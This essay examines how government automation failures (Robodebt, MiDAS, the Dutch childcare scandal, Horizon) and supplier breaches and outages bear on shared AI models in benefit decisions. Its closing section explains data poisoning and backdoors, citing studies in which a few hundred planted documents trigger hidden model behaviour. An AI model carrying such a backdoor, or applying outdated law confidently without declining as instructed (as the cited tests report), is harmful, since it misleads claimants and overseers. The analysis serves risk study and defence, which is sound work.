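Governments have already used computers to apply a few mistaken rules to everyone, and courts and inquiries have documented the results. American officials used ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose humanities grants to cancel, but none of the systems below used a language model, and most were much simpler. They did, however, affect real claimants on a large scale, which no laboratory test can do.

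### Robodebt

Australian law bases each social security payment on what the recipient actually earned that fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings, while employers report pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. When the two didn't match, officials at the Department of Human Services used to check the most suspicious files and ask employers for details. Between 2015 and 2019, the department replaced most of this work with an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) explains that the scheme divided the employer's total evenly between the fortnights of the year, or of the period the employer had given. If the average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the department assumed it had overpaid.

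Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the next 13, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefit.

If *B(y)* is the benefit due to someone who earns *y* in a fortnight, her debt is

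$$\text{debt}=\sum_{t}\,[B(y_t)-B(\bar{y})]$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is what she reported, *ȳ* is the average, and the sum covers the fortnights when she was on benefit. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She received A$550 a fortnight, but the average implies that she should have received A$100. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10% penalty, and she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, by exactly the same amount, but she wasn't on benefit then, so the two mistakes don't cancel out.

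Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it harmed people with irregular work. Similarly, averaging good and bad weeks harms claimants whose seizures come in clusters, but not those with steady back pain.

Officials had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year. At that pace, the department would have needed 43 years to get through the 866,857 mismatches it wanted to pursue from only three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. The last stage of testing had involved about 1,000 people, and nobody had properly evaluated the earlier pilots. The new cases were also weaker, because officials had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably found most of the money that people really owed.

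The letter gave an income figure and told the recipient to go online and explain it. The department left out the compliance team's phone number because the savings depended on keeping people away from staff. Anyone who disagreed had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year. They had no warning that the system would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

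Others never saw the letter because they had moved. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and at that rate 12,000 of each week's 20,000 letters would have gone unanswered. When a letter went unanswered, the department raised an averaged debt, which it could recover from later benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

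In late 2014, before the first letter went out, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. By December 2016 the media were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain the error. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that he thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he worked out in 2017 what the department seemed to be doing.

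The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix some technical problems. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister.

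Members of an appeals tribunal also kept setting aside debts based on averaged income. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, about five years after the first legal warning and almost three after the public outcry.

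Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach's (2026) Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement and will pay up to A$548.5 million more under a second. Its total cost is more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

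In one respect, this shared mistake was easier to correct than thousands of unrelated ones would have been. The unlawful debts all came from the same calculation, so in 2020 the government could promise to refund or cancel every one of them. But it couldn't reverse the consequences in bulk. Beach notes many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims, and the new settlement covers some bereaved people who developed a psychiatric illness. Eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of what they lost. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal, the law firm administering it, expects to start making the individual payments in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the letters went out.

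### MiDAS

Michigan made a very similar mistake at about the same time. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter, using a method that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes as "income-spreading". A claimant who worked six weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other seven could therefore appear to have had wages in all thirteen.

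If the figures seemed to conflict, the claimant got a questionnaire. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission that leads to an overpayment, and an unreturned form is poor evidence of intent. MiDAS could then issue the notice and start collecting the money without any human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then questions.

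The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received notices in December 2014, nine months after his benefits ended, claiming that he had misled the agency and owed $19,910. He followed the required process, protesting online and on time. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund anyway. Three months after the seizure, and almost ten months after the notices, the agency read the information he had submitted, declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money.

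Lawsuits, reports by a local television station and pressure from Congressman Sander Levin drew attention to the problem. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, after 22 months. A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them (FOX 17, 2016).

The agency then had to find out how many of its accusations were wrong. It first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*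 (2017) reports that, halfway through, reviewers had reversed 47.5% of these.

Human involvement may have reduced errors, but it didn't necessarily halve the error rate. Staff didn't get a random selection of cases, and the ones left to the computer may have been weaker. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent, because reviewers reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't.

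Of the reversed cases that had involved staff, 72% were reversed because the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice the federal Labor Department later disallowed. So staff had often let the formula's mistake through, presumably because the formula was the agency's standard method.

Nothing suggests that Australia and Michigan shared any software. They seem to have made the same error separately, much as Knight and Leveson's students did. Both governments probably made it because tax and wage records give totals for long periods, benefits depend on income in short ones, and dividing the totals is the easiest way to estimate that income. Two agencies that bought their systems from different suppliers could easily both make this mistake.

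By August 2017 Michigan had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million (Associated Press, 2017). A month earlier it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Compensation beyond refunds took much longer and reached fewer people. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants (Carr, 2024). The number was small partly because a filing deadline limited the class to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), 17 months after its automated system, MiDAS, began making these decisions.

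### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is harder to blame on a computer. The state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents cover the rest of the cost. For years the tax authority, which runs the allowance, read the law as all or nothing. If a mother had to pay €1,000 of a €12,000 annual childcare bill but could document only €800, the authority could reclaim her entire €11,000 allowance. A missing signature could have the same effect. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

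In 2013, the authority introduced a risk model to help decide which parents officials would check. The model learned from earlier cases to score each application, and officials examined those that scored highest. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

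The model affected a parent's chance of being selected, unfairly raising it for foreign nationals, while the all-or-nothing rule determined how much a selected parent lost. If the authority had reclaimed only the unproven €200, or a proportionate share of the allowance, a wrongly selected parent would have faced some paperwork and a modest bill. Selecting parents at random would have reduced the discrimination, but the rule would still have ruined many of them.

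Officials also placed many families under suspicion without using the model. After a fraud scandal embarrassed the government in 2013, a special team looked for dishonest childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects too. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of several hundred parents who had used one agency in Eindhoven. This correlated error was almost entirely human, because officials chose the agency and applied the same suspicion to everyone on its books.

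A lawyer for some of these parents fought the tax authority for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated them unfairly, and one of the authority's own legal advisers wrote in an internal memo that it should compensate them, but it did not act on her advice. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pressing for documents. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments exceed €1.2 billion.

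### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in 1999, recorded how much money each branch should have. When the cash fell short of the record, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist.

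By then, English courts had presumed for almost two decades that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working. Once Parliament removed that requirement, a subpostmaster who suspected a fault had to produce some evidence of it, but most of the evidence was in records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Many subpostmasters also recalled being told that nobody else was having trouble.

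Horizon's bugs produced shortfalls in different branches at different times, so each looked like one person's dishonesty. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and parliament overturned most of the convictions that still stood with a single law in 2024. Robodebt's letters resembled one another, so recipients could compare them and see what the department was doing. A shared flaw in an AI model could cause scattered errors that seem unrelated, as Horizon's did, or similar errors that people can compare, as Robodebt's were.

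### How far the comparison with language models goes

Before these systems, staff time limited how far a mistake could spread. An Australian official who wrongly averaged people's incomes could do so only as fast as she could work through their files. Older software removed that limit for arithmetic, and a language model could remove it for work that involves reading, such as assessing a seizure diary. But each of these earlier systems served one organisation and made one kind of decision. Michigan's tax office handed over Bauserman's refund because it acted on the unemployment agency's finding, not because it repeated the error in its own assessment. So the cases are good evidence that an error can spread through a whole benefit programme, but only indirect evidence about a government in which many agencies share a model.

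Automation caused harm partly because the people affected had to disprove its errors. Australia had compared benefit and tax records for years without a scandal, because officials used to ask about a mismatch first. Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Michigan treated an unreturned form as fraud, Dutch parents had to document every payment, and British subpostmasters had to cast doubt on a computer system they couldn't inspect. A government could use a language model's findings to prompt questions or to impose penalties. If the model wrongly concludes that a man's seizures are under control, the harm depends largely on whether the office phones him or stops his payments until he replies.

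People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, and anyone who read a description of it could spot the problem, as the government's lawyers did in 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing them would have exposed the averaging almost immediately. An agency that used a language model could publish its prompt, but the prompt wouldn't show a tendency the model acquired in training.

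Robodebt's rules were very rigid. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A language model reading a claimant's file might well detect that she had lost her job in December. It is less certain that the model would act on this, since models tend to follow a legal instruction even when the result is unfair.

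These cases also can't show how often automation goes wrong, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and not into systems that work. A fair estimate would need a list of all the automated systems that governments run, including any that have paid pensions correctly for thirty years.

The delays in stopping these systems are probably the most relevant part of the record, and they had little to do with technology. In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers identified the problem years before it stopped. Staff could also apply the bad rule by hand, as they did in Australia's manual version of Robodebt in 2015, when officials relied on the same tax figures and raised debts when people didn't answer. If a government's AI model had a similar flaw, someone would have to find it, and someone with the authority to stop using the model would have to be willing to do so, possibly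 giving up promised savings on the scale of Robodebt's A$1.7 billion.

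## When a shared government IT supplier fails or is breached

Robodebt and MiDAS spread mistakes that the agencies had made. A supplier's mistake can spread further, because it may reach every agency that buys from it. The best guide to what would happen if an AI vendor failed is probably the record of companies that sell governments network software, email and security tools.

### An intrusion inside a trusted update

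SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019. The intruders first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds unknowingly included in several updates. Customers who downloaded those updates from late March to early June gave the intruders hidden access to their systems.

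The malicious code in the SolarWinds update did nothing for about two weeks, which helped it avoid detection. It then collected information about the customer's systems, which the intruders used to decide whether the customer was worth pursuing. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders broke into fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official said nine federal agencies were among those broken into.

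The intruders therefore used less than 1% of the access they could have had. They wanted intelligence, so somebody had to choose the targets and search each one. GAO notes that they could have carried out far more destructive operations. A destructive attack might also have reached many more of the 18,000, since nobody would have had to read through stolen material.

A security firm discovered the first evidence of the breach in November 2020, more than seven months after the first infected update. An agency that had skipped those updates would have been safer, even though installing updates promptly is normally good practice. Few agencies were well placed to catch the problem themselves. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites an earlier review of 23 agencies, which found that none had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing risks from suppliers.

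### One key for every mailbox

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the service gives them a digital pass, called a token, signed with a secret key. Other parts of the system accept the token because of the signature, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens. In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to China began forging them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key and the flaw together gave the group "full access to essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world." The group opened mailboxes at 22 organisations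 and 503 personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Like the SolarWinds intruders, it used only a small part of its access.

The Board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had contributed to a major cloud outage. It didn't automate the process or build an alarm for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked two years after Microsoft had meant to retire it. Stopping the replacements reduced the risk of another shared outage but made a breach more likely.

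The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department's security staff spotted unusual activity in its email system on 15 June, and the next day they saw several warnings from an alert they had written themselves. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service, so an agency with a cheaper licence could not have used the alert. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June.

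Nine months later, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. It had published a post with a likely explanation in September 2023. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024. In the meantime, customers had to judge their risk using an explanation that Microsoft knew was unreliable.

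The Board blamed Microsoft's security culture, not the use of cloud email in general. Google, Amazon and Oracle all had protections that Microsoft lacked. Oracle's cloud, for example, requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, so a thief who stole a key would presumably gain access to only one customer's data.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another breach, this time by the Russian service that had attacked SolarWinds. The intruders had read sensitive corporate email, and Microsoft later reported that they had reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board, which did not investigate this breach, saw it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet fixed its weaknesses.

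### A faulty file on 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file, with no intruder involved. The file disabled more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

The file contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble, because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never checked it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read information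 that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st piece of information. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it also assumed that the software would supply 21 pieces of information, so it could not catch this mistake. Similarly, a copy of an AI model would be poor at catching the original's misreading of a benefit rule.

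CrowdStrike runs a long series of tests on each new version of its Windows software, including a Microsoft certification programme. But the faulty file counted as configuration data, not code, so the company could send it out between versions without repeating all of these tests. The certification therefore gave customers good evidence about the software but much weaker evidence about the rules it would receive later.

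After the crash, CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made its software check for missing information and hired two outside firms to review its code. It also began testing each new set of rules more thoroughly, releasing it in stages and letting customers choose when and where to install it. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they didn't use the file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains. An organisation with a mixture of operating systems would have kept some machines running even if it had installed CrowdStrike on all of them. Variety in one layer of a system can limit the damage when a shared supplier in another layer fails.

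### Free upgrades and weak checks

A breach may leave a government more dependent on the companies involved, because they are often best able to help. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked large technology companies to strengthen federal security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) treats this as a lesson that free offers are never really free, and compares it to the government's recent cheap deals for AI.

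A free upgrade can be expensive to give up, because an agency that accepts one will train its staff on the new tools and build its security procedures around them. If the supplier later charges for the tools, the agency must either pay or redo much of that work with another company. The upgrade may still be worth having. The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion using a log from a premium Microsoft product, and more agencies might have detected it if they had all had that log.

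Federal AI prices have begun to follow a similar path. ChatGPT went from $1 per agency to discounted usage-based pricing, and USAi went from free to paid. These changes don't show that any agency is locked in, since several vendors still compete for the work and staff can change chatbots more easily than an agency can change its email system. But switching becomes harder once an agency has tested its prompts on one model and its officials are used to that model's summaries.

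Dudley also reports weaknesses in how the government vets cloud services. A small federal office meant to ensure their security was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The cloud companies also pay the supposedly independent assessors who verify their security claims, which is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that any particular assessment was wrong. If many agencies rely on one assessment, a mistake in it exposes all of them. Even an agency that buys from a second supplier may be relying on the same assessors.

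### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook email, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and American air traffic control all had major outages. Many people suspected a common cause, but The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" the outages were connected. Microsoft had been bringing new servers online before Outlook failed, while aviation officials blamed work to replace old copper wiring. Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, said the outages looked connected but all the available evidence suggested they weren't.

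Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software caused shortfalls that looked like hundreds of unrelated thefts. The timing of failures is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a cause, and investigators need to look at how each one happened.

Senator Mark Warner suggested a looser connection. AI tools had recently found many security flaws, and he argued that the pressure to fix them was straining systems that weren't built for such rapid change. If he is right, organisations with no supplier in common could still have more outages at the same time. But the explanations for the Outlook and air traffic failures involve new servers and new network equipment, not security fixes, so they offer little support for his theory.

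The air traffic failure does show what can happen when a government depends on one contractor. L3Harris runs the network that connects the control centres of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On the afternoon of 13 November, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds began to overwhelm old equipment on the network. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the overload disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights, though the stoppage did not cause all of the cancellations.

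The FAA traced the flood to two sites, one of them a radio facility in Arkansas where L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once the company blocked both sites. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress that a contractor had accidentally set off the failure while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). He called it a "bad installation" (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). The Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate.

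Hanson notes that one of the companies that became L3Harris caused an earlier FAA outage in 2009, when its technician misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. The FAA still relied on the company 17 years later. It may have been the best available, but replacing the contractor that runs a national network would also be slow and risky.

If L3Harris's explanation is right, variety contributed to this failure, because two kinds of router had to work together and couldn't. The Cyber Safety Review Board found a similar problem at Microsoft, where using several pieces of software to check login tokens made it harder to apply the right checks everywhere and slowed the repair. Governments that add suppliers for safety also add connections between systems, any of which can fail.

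### When one large supplier is safer

Microsoft's email software also provides some of the best evidence for concentration. In March 2021, two years before the cloud breach, Microsoft reported serious flaws in Exchange Server, the version of its email software that customers run on their own machines. According to GAO, about 400,000 customers were at risk, including federal agencies. Intruders linked to China's Ministry of State Security were already using the flaws. Each customer had to protect its own servers, and intruders could remain even after a customer installed the fix, because they had sometimes created another way in.

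In the 2023 cloud breach, Microsoft could cancel the stolen key for everyone at once. The intruders almost immediately began trying to trick people into giving them access, which suggests that the forged tokens no longer worked. A small agency with no security staff would probably prefer a central repair like this to having to fix its own server before an intruder found it.

Running their own servers did not protect the 400,000 Exchange Server customers from a flaw in the software they shared, and it made the repair slower. An agency that runs a downloaded AI model on its own machines could be in the same position, because the vendor couldn't correct the agency's copy.

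Suppose 20 agencies each have their own small supplier, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, one agency a year suffers a breach. If all 20 move to the same larger supplier, which has a 1% chance, the average falls to 0.2 agencies a year, but about once a century all 20 suffer a breach together. The larger supplier is the better choice unless a simultaneous breach does more than five times as much harm as 20 separate ones.

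When a breach exposes emails from many agencies, the harm probably doesn't grow faster than the number of agencies affected, because intruders have limited time to read what they steal. The harm from a shutdown can, because agencies can often help one another through a local failure, but not if they have all stopped working. It also depends on how long the shutdown lasts, so a supplier that restores service within an hour could be a good choice even if its outages affect every agency.

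The 1% figure is also uncertain. Large suppliers can afford better security teams, but the Cyber Safety Review Board warns that cloud companies attract many kinds of attacker because so many customers use them. Microsoft, one of the largest, lacked protections that its main rivals had, although Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen significant effort by the company to strengthen its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The case for concentration therefore depends on the large supplier being good at security, and agencies need some way to check that besides its size.

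### What carries over to AI suppliers

Agencies that use a commercial AI model also depend on its supplier's updates, the credentials that control access and the data centres that run it.

A new model version resembles an Orion update because it comes from a company the agency already trusts and the agency can't easily inspect what is inside. If someone had tampered with the model's training, the agency would receive the effects of the tampering along with the improvements. CrowdStrike's faulty file is more like a change to the vendor's system prompt. Both are configuration, which a company can alter without releasing new software, and both can expose a weakness that was harmless before. A vendor might add an instruction to write shorter summaries, and the model might then leave out claimants' seizure diaries, which tests of the old configuration wouldn't have detected.

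Stolen credentials could expose medical records and other private files as well as email, because agencies that use a model to assess claims must give it those files. A key that worked across a shared platform could open files from all of these agencies. A key that also let its holder change the model's instructions would be worse, because the holder could alter decisions. Former officials and security experts warn in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that agencies' adoption of AI could open new paths into government networks.

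The SolarWinds intruders pursued fewer than 100 customers, probably in part because each one took work. Someone who altered a shared model would be much less limited, because the model would apply the change to every new case without further effort.

Hosting failures are the most directly relevant to a shared AI model. If the data centres or the network between them fail, every agency that depends on them loses its model, just as the air traffic centres lost a reliable network. A second vendor helps only if its model runs somewhere else. Officials could also decide urgent claims by hand, but only if the agency still employs enough people who know how.

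Unlike a crash, a failure of judgment can leave a system running. CrowdStrike's customers could see at once that their computers weren't working. A model with a corrupted instruction would keep producing fluent assessments on time, and its wrong refusals would look much like its correct ones. This would be closer to the SolarWinds intrusion, which went unnoticed for months while customers kept using Orion. SolarWinds investigators eventually had a specific malicious file to look for, but there may be no equivalent in a benefit decision that is wrong only because the model gave too little weight to a claimant's worst weeks.

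A small corruption that goes unnoticed can do more harm than a complete outage. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year handles about 400 each working day. If its model fails for a day, about 400 people wait a little longer. If the model instead wrongly refuses an extra 1 in 20 claims for seven months, about 2,900 people lose a benefit they are owed. Some will appeal, but perhaps nobody will connect their cases.

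Repair would also take longer. Once a crashed computer is working again, the problem is largely over, and cancelling a stolen key stops anyone from using it. Correcting a model prevents new mistakes but leaves the old decisions in place, so the agency would have to work out which ones the corrupted version affected. Poor records made a similar task difficult after both breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion might have begun earlier than the company had reported. GAO found that agencies had kept different records, which limited the evidence they could collect about SolarWinds. A benefits office that hadn't recorded which model version and prompt it used for each claim might have to reopen every refusal from the affected period, including thousands that were correct.

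## Flaws and tampering inside the model

A supplier can also deliver a model with a fault in its weights, which causes no outage and leaves no malicious file to find. A tendency such as averaging the good and bad weeks comes from many weights acting together, so nobody can simply look it up and delete it. Every copy of the model has the fault, so moving the model to another data centre or restoring it from a backup does not remove it. An agency that fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples) starts from the same weights and may keep the fault without knowing it.

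### Faults that nobody intended

The simplest case is out-of-date law. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who wanted to contest the end of a tenancy on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model trained only on data from before the change, with no other source to draw on, will probably still give every housing office in the country the old rule, which became wrong everywhere at once without any change to the model.

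*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used this example in a test of 115 questions about recent amendments to German statutes. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24% of the time. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing might have scored higher. The prompt told both models to decline if they lacked information, but Claude declined only 22 times and ChatGPT never did. They usually applied the old rule confidently. A second vendor would have helped little here, because both models' training data ended too early.

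When given the statutes in force on the relevant date, the models reached the right outcome 83–87% of the time, although only about half of their answers had fully correct reasoning. This makes outdated law one of the easier faults to fix, since legislatures announce their changes. Web search was much less reliable (47% for ChatGPT and 63% for Claude).

Newer models can make the opposite mistake. An appeal or a backdated claim may depend on the law as it stood years ago. On such questions, ChatGPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 73% with the dated statutes. An agency's own library can also introduce errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes experiments by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. If a central office forgot to replace an old regulation in a shared library,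 every agency's model could perform worse than with no library at all.

A model can also do badly on law that was in force long before its training ended. India amended its law on enforcing contracts in 2018. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was right in all 20 test cases on older topics, such as offer and acceptance, but in only seven of ten on the amendment and related developments. Perplexity got six of those ten right and Meta AI got five. Ten cases are very few, and the study couldn't determine the cause. A plausible cause is that decades of judgments and textbooks describe the old rule and far fewer describe the new one. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of accounts of steady back pain but hardly any of seizures that come in clusters could do worse on disability claims involving those seizures.

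The hardest of these faults to find is a tendency that shows only in unusual cases. If a fraction *f* of claims would reveal it, a random test of *n* claims will miss it entirely with probability

$$(1-f)^n$$

Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves clustered seizures. A test of 500 claims has a 61% chance of containing none. A test of 3,000 has only a 5% chance of containing none, but it will probably contain only about three, and three wrong refusals are easy to overlook among the 150 errors expected from a model with a 5% error rate. Testers could deliberately include more of these claims, but only if they already suspected that clustered seizures were a problem.

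An agency can introduce a flaw itself by fine-tuning a model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. An office that fine-tuned a model to write shorter refusal letters would therefore be wise to test it on other tasks too.

### Behaviour that somebody plants

Someone could also deliberately put a fault into the weights. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and anyone can add to it, so an attacker can plant harmful examples where a developer may collect them. This is called data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

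In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to tamper with a model, whatever its size. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour.

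A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution.

The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. Making a model quietly refuse certain benefits claimants might take far more poisoned text. The researchers also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. When they planted a different behaviour (switching from English to German) and then continued training on clean text, that behaviour gradually weakened. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents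 into the training data at all, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker can no longer change it.

Two studies from 2026 address some of these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. It estimates that such comments could reach training data through about 0.13% of web pages, after developers filter out poor text. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection.

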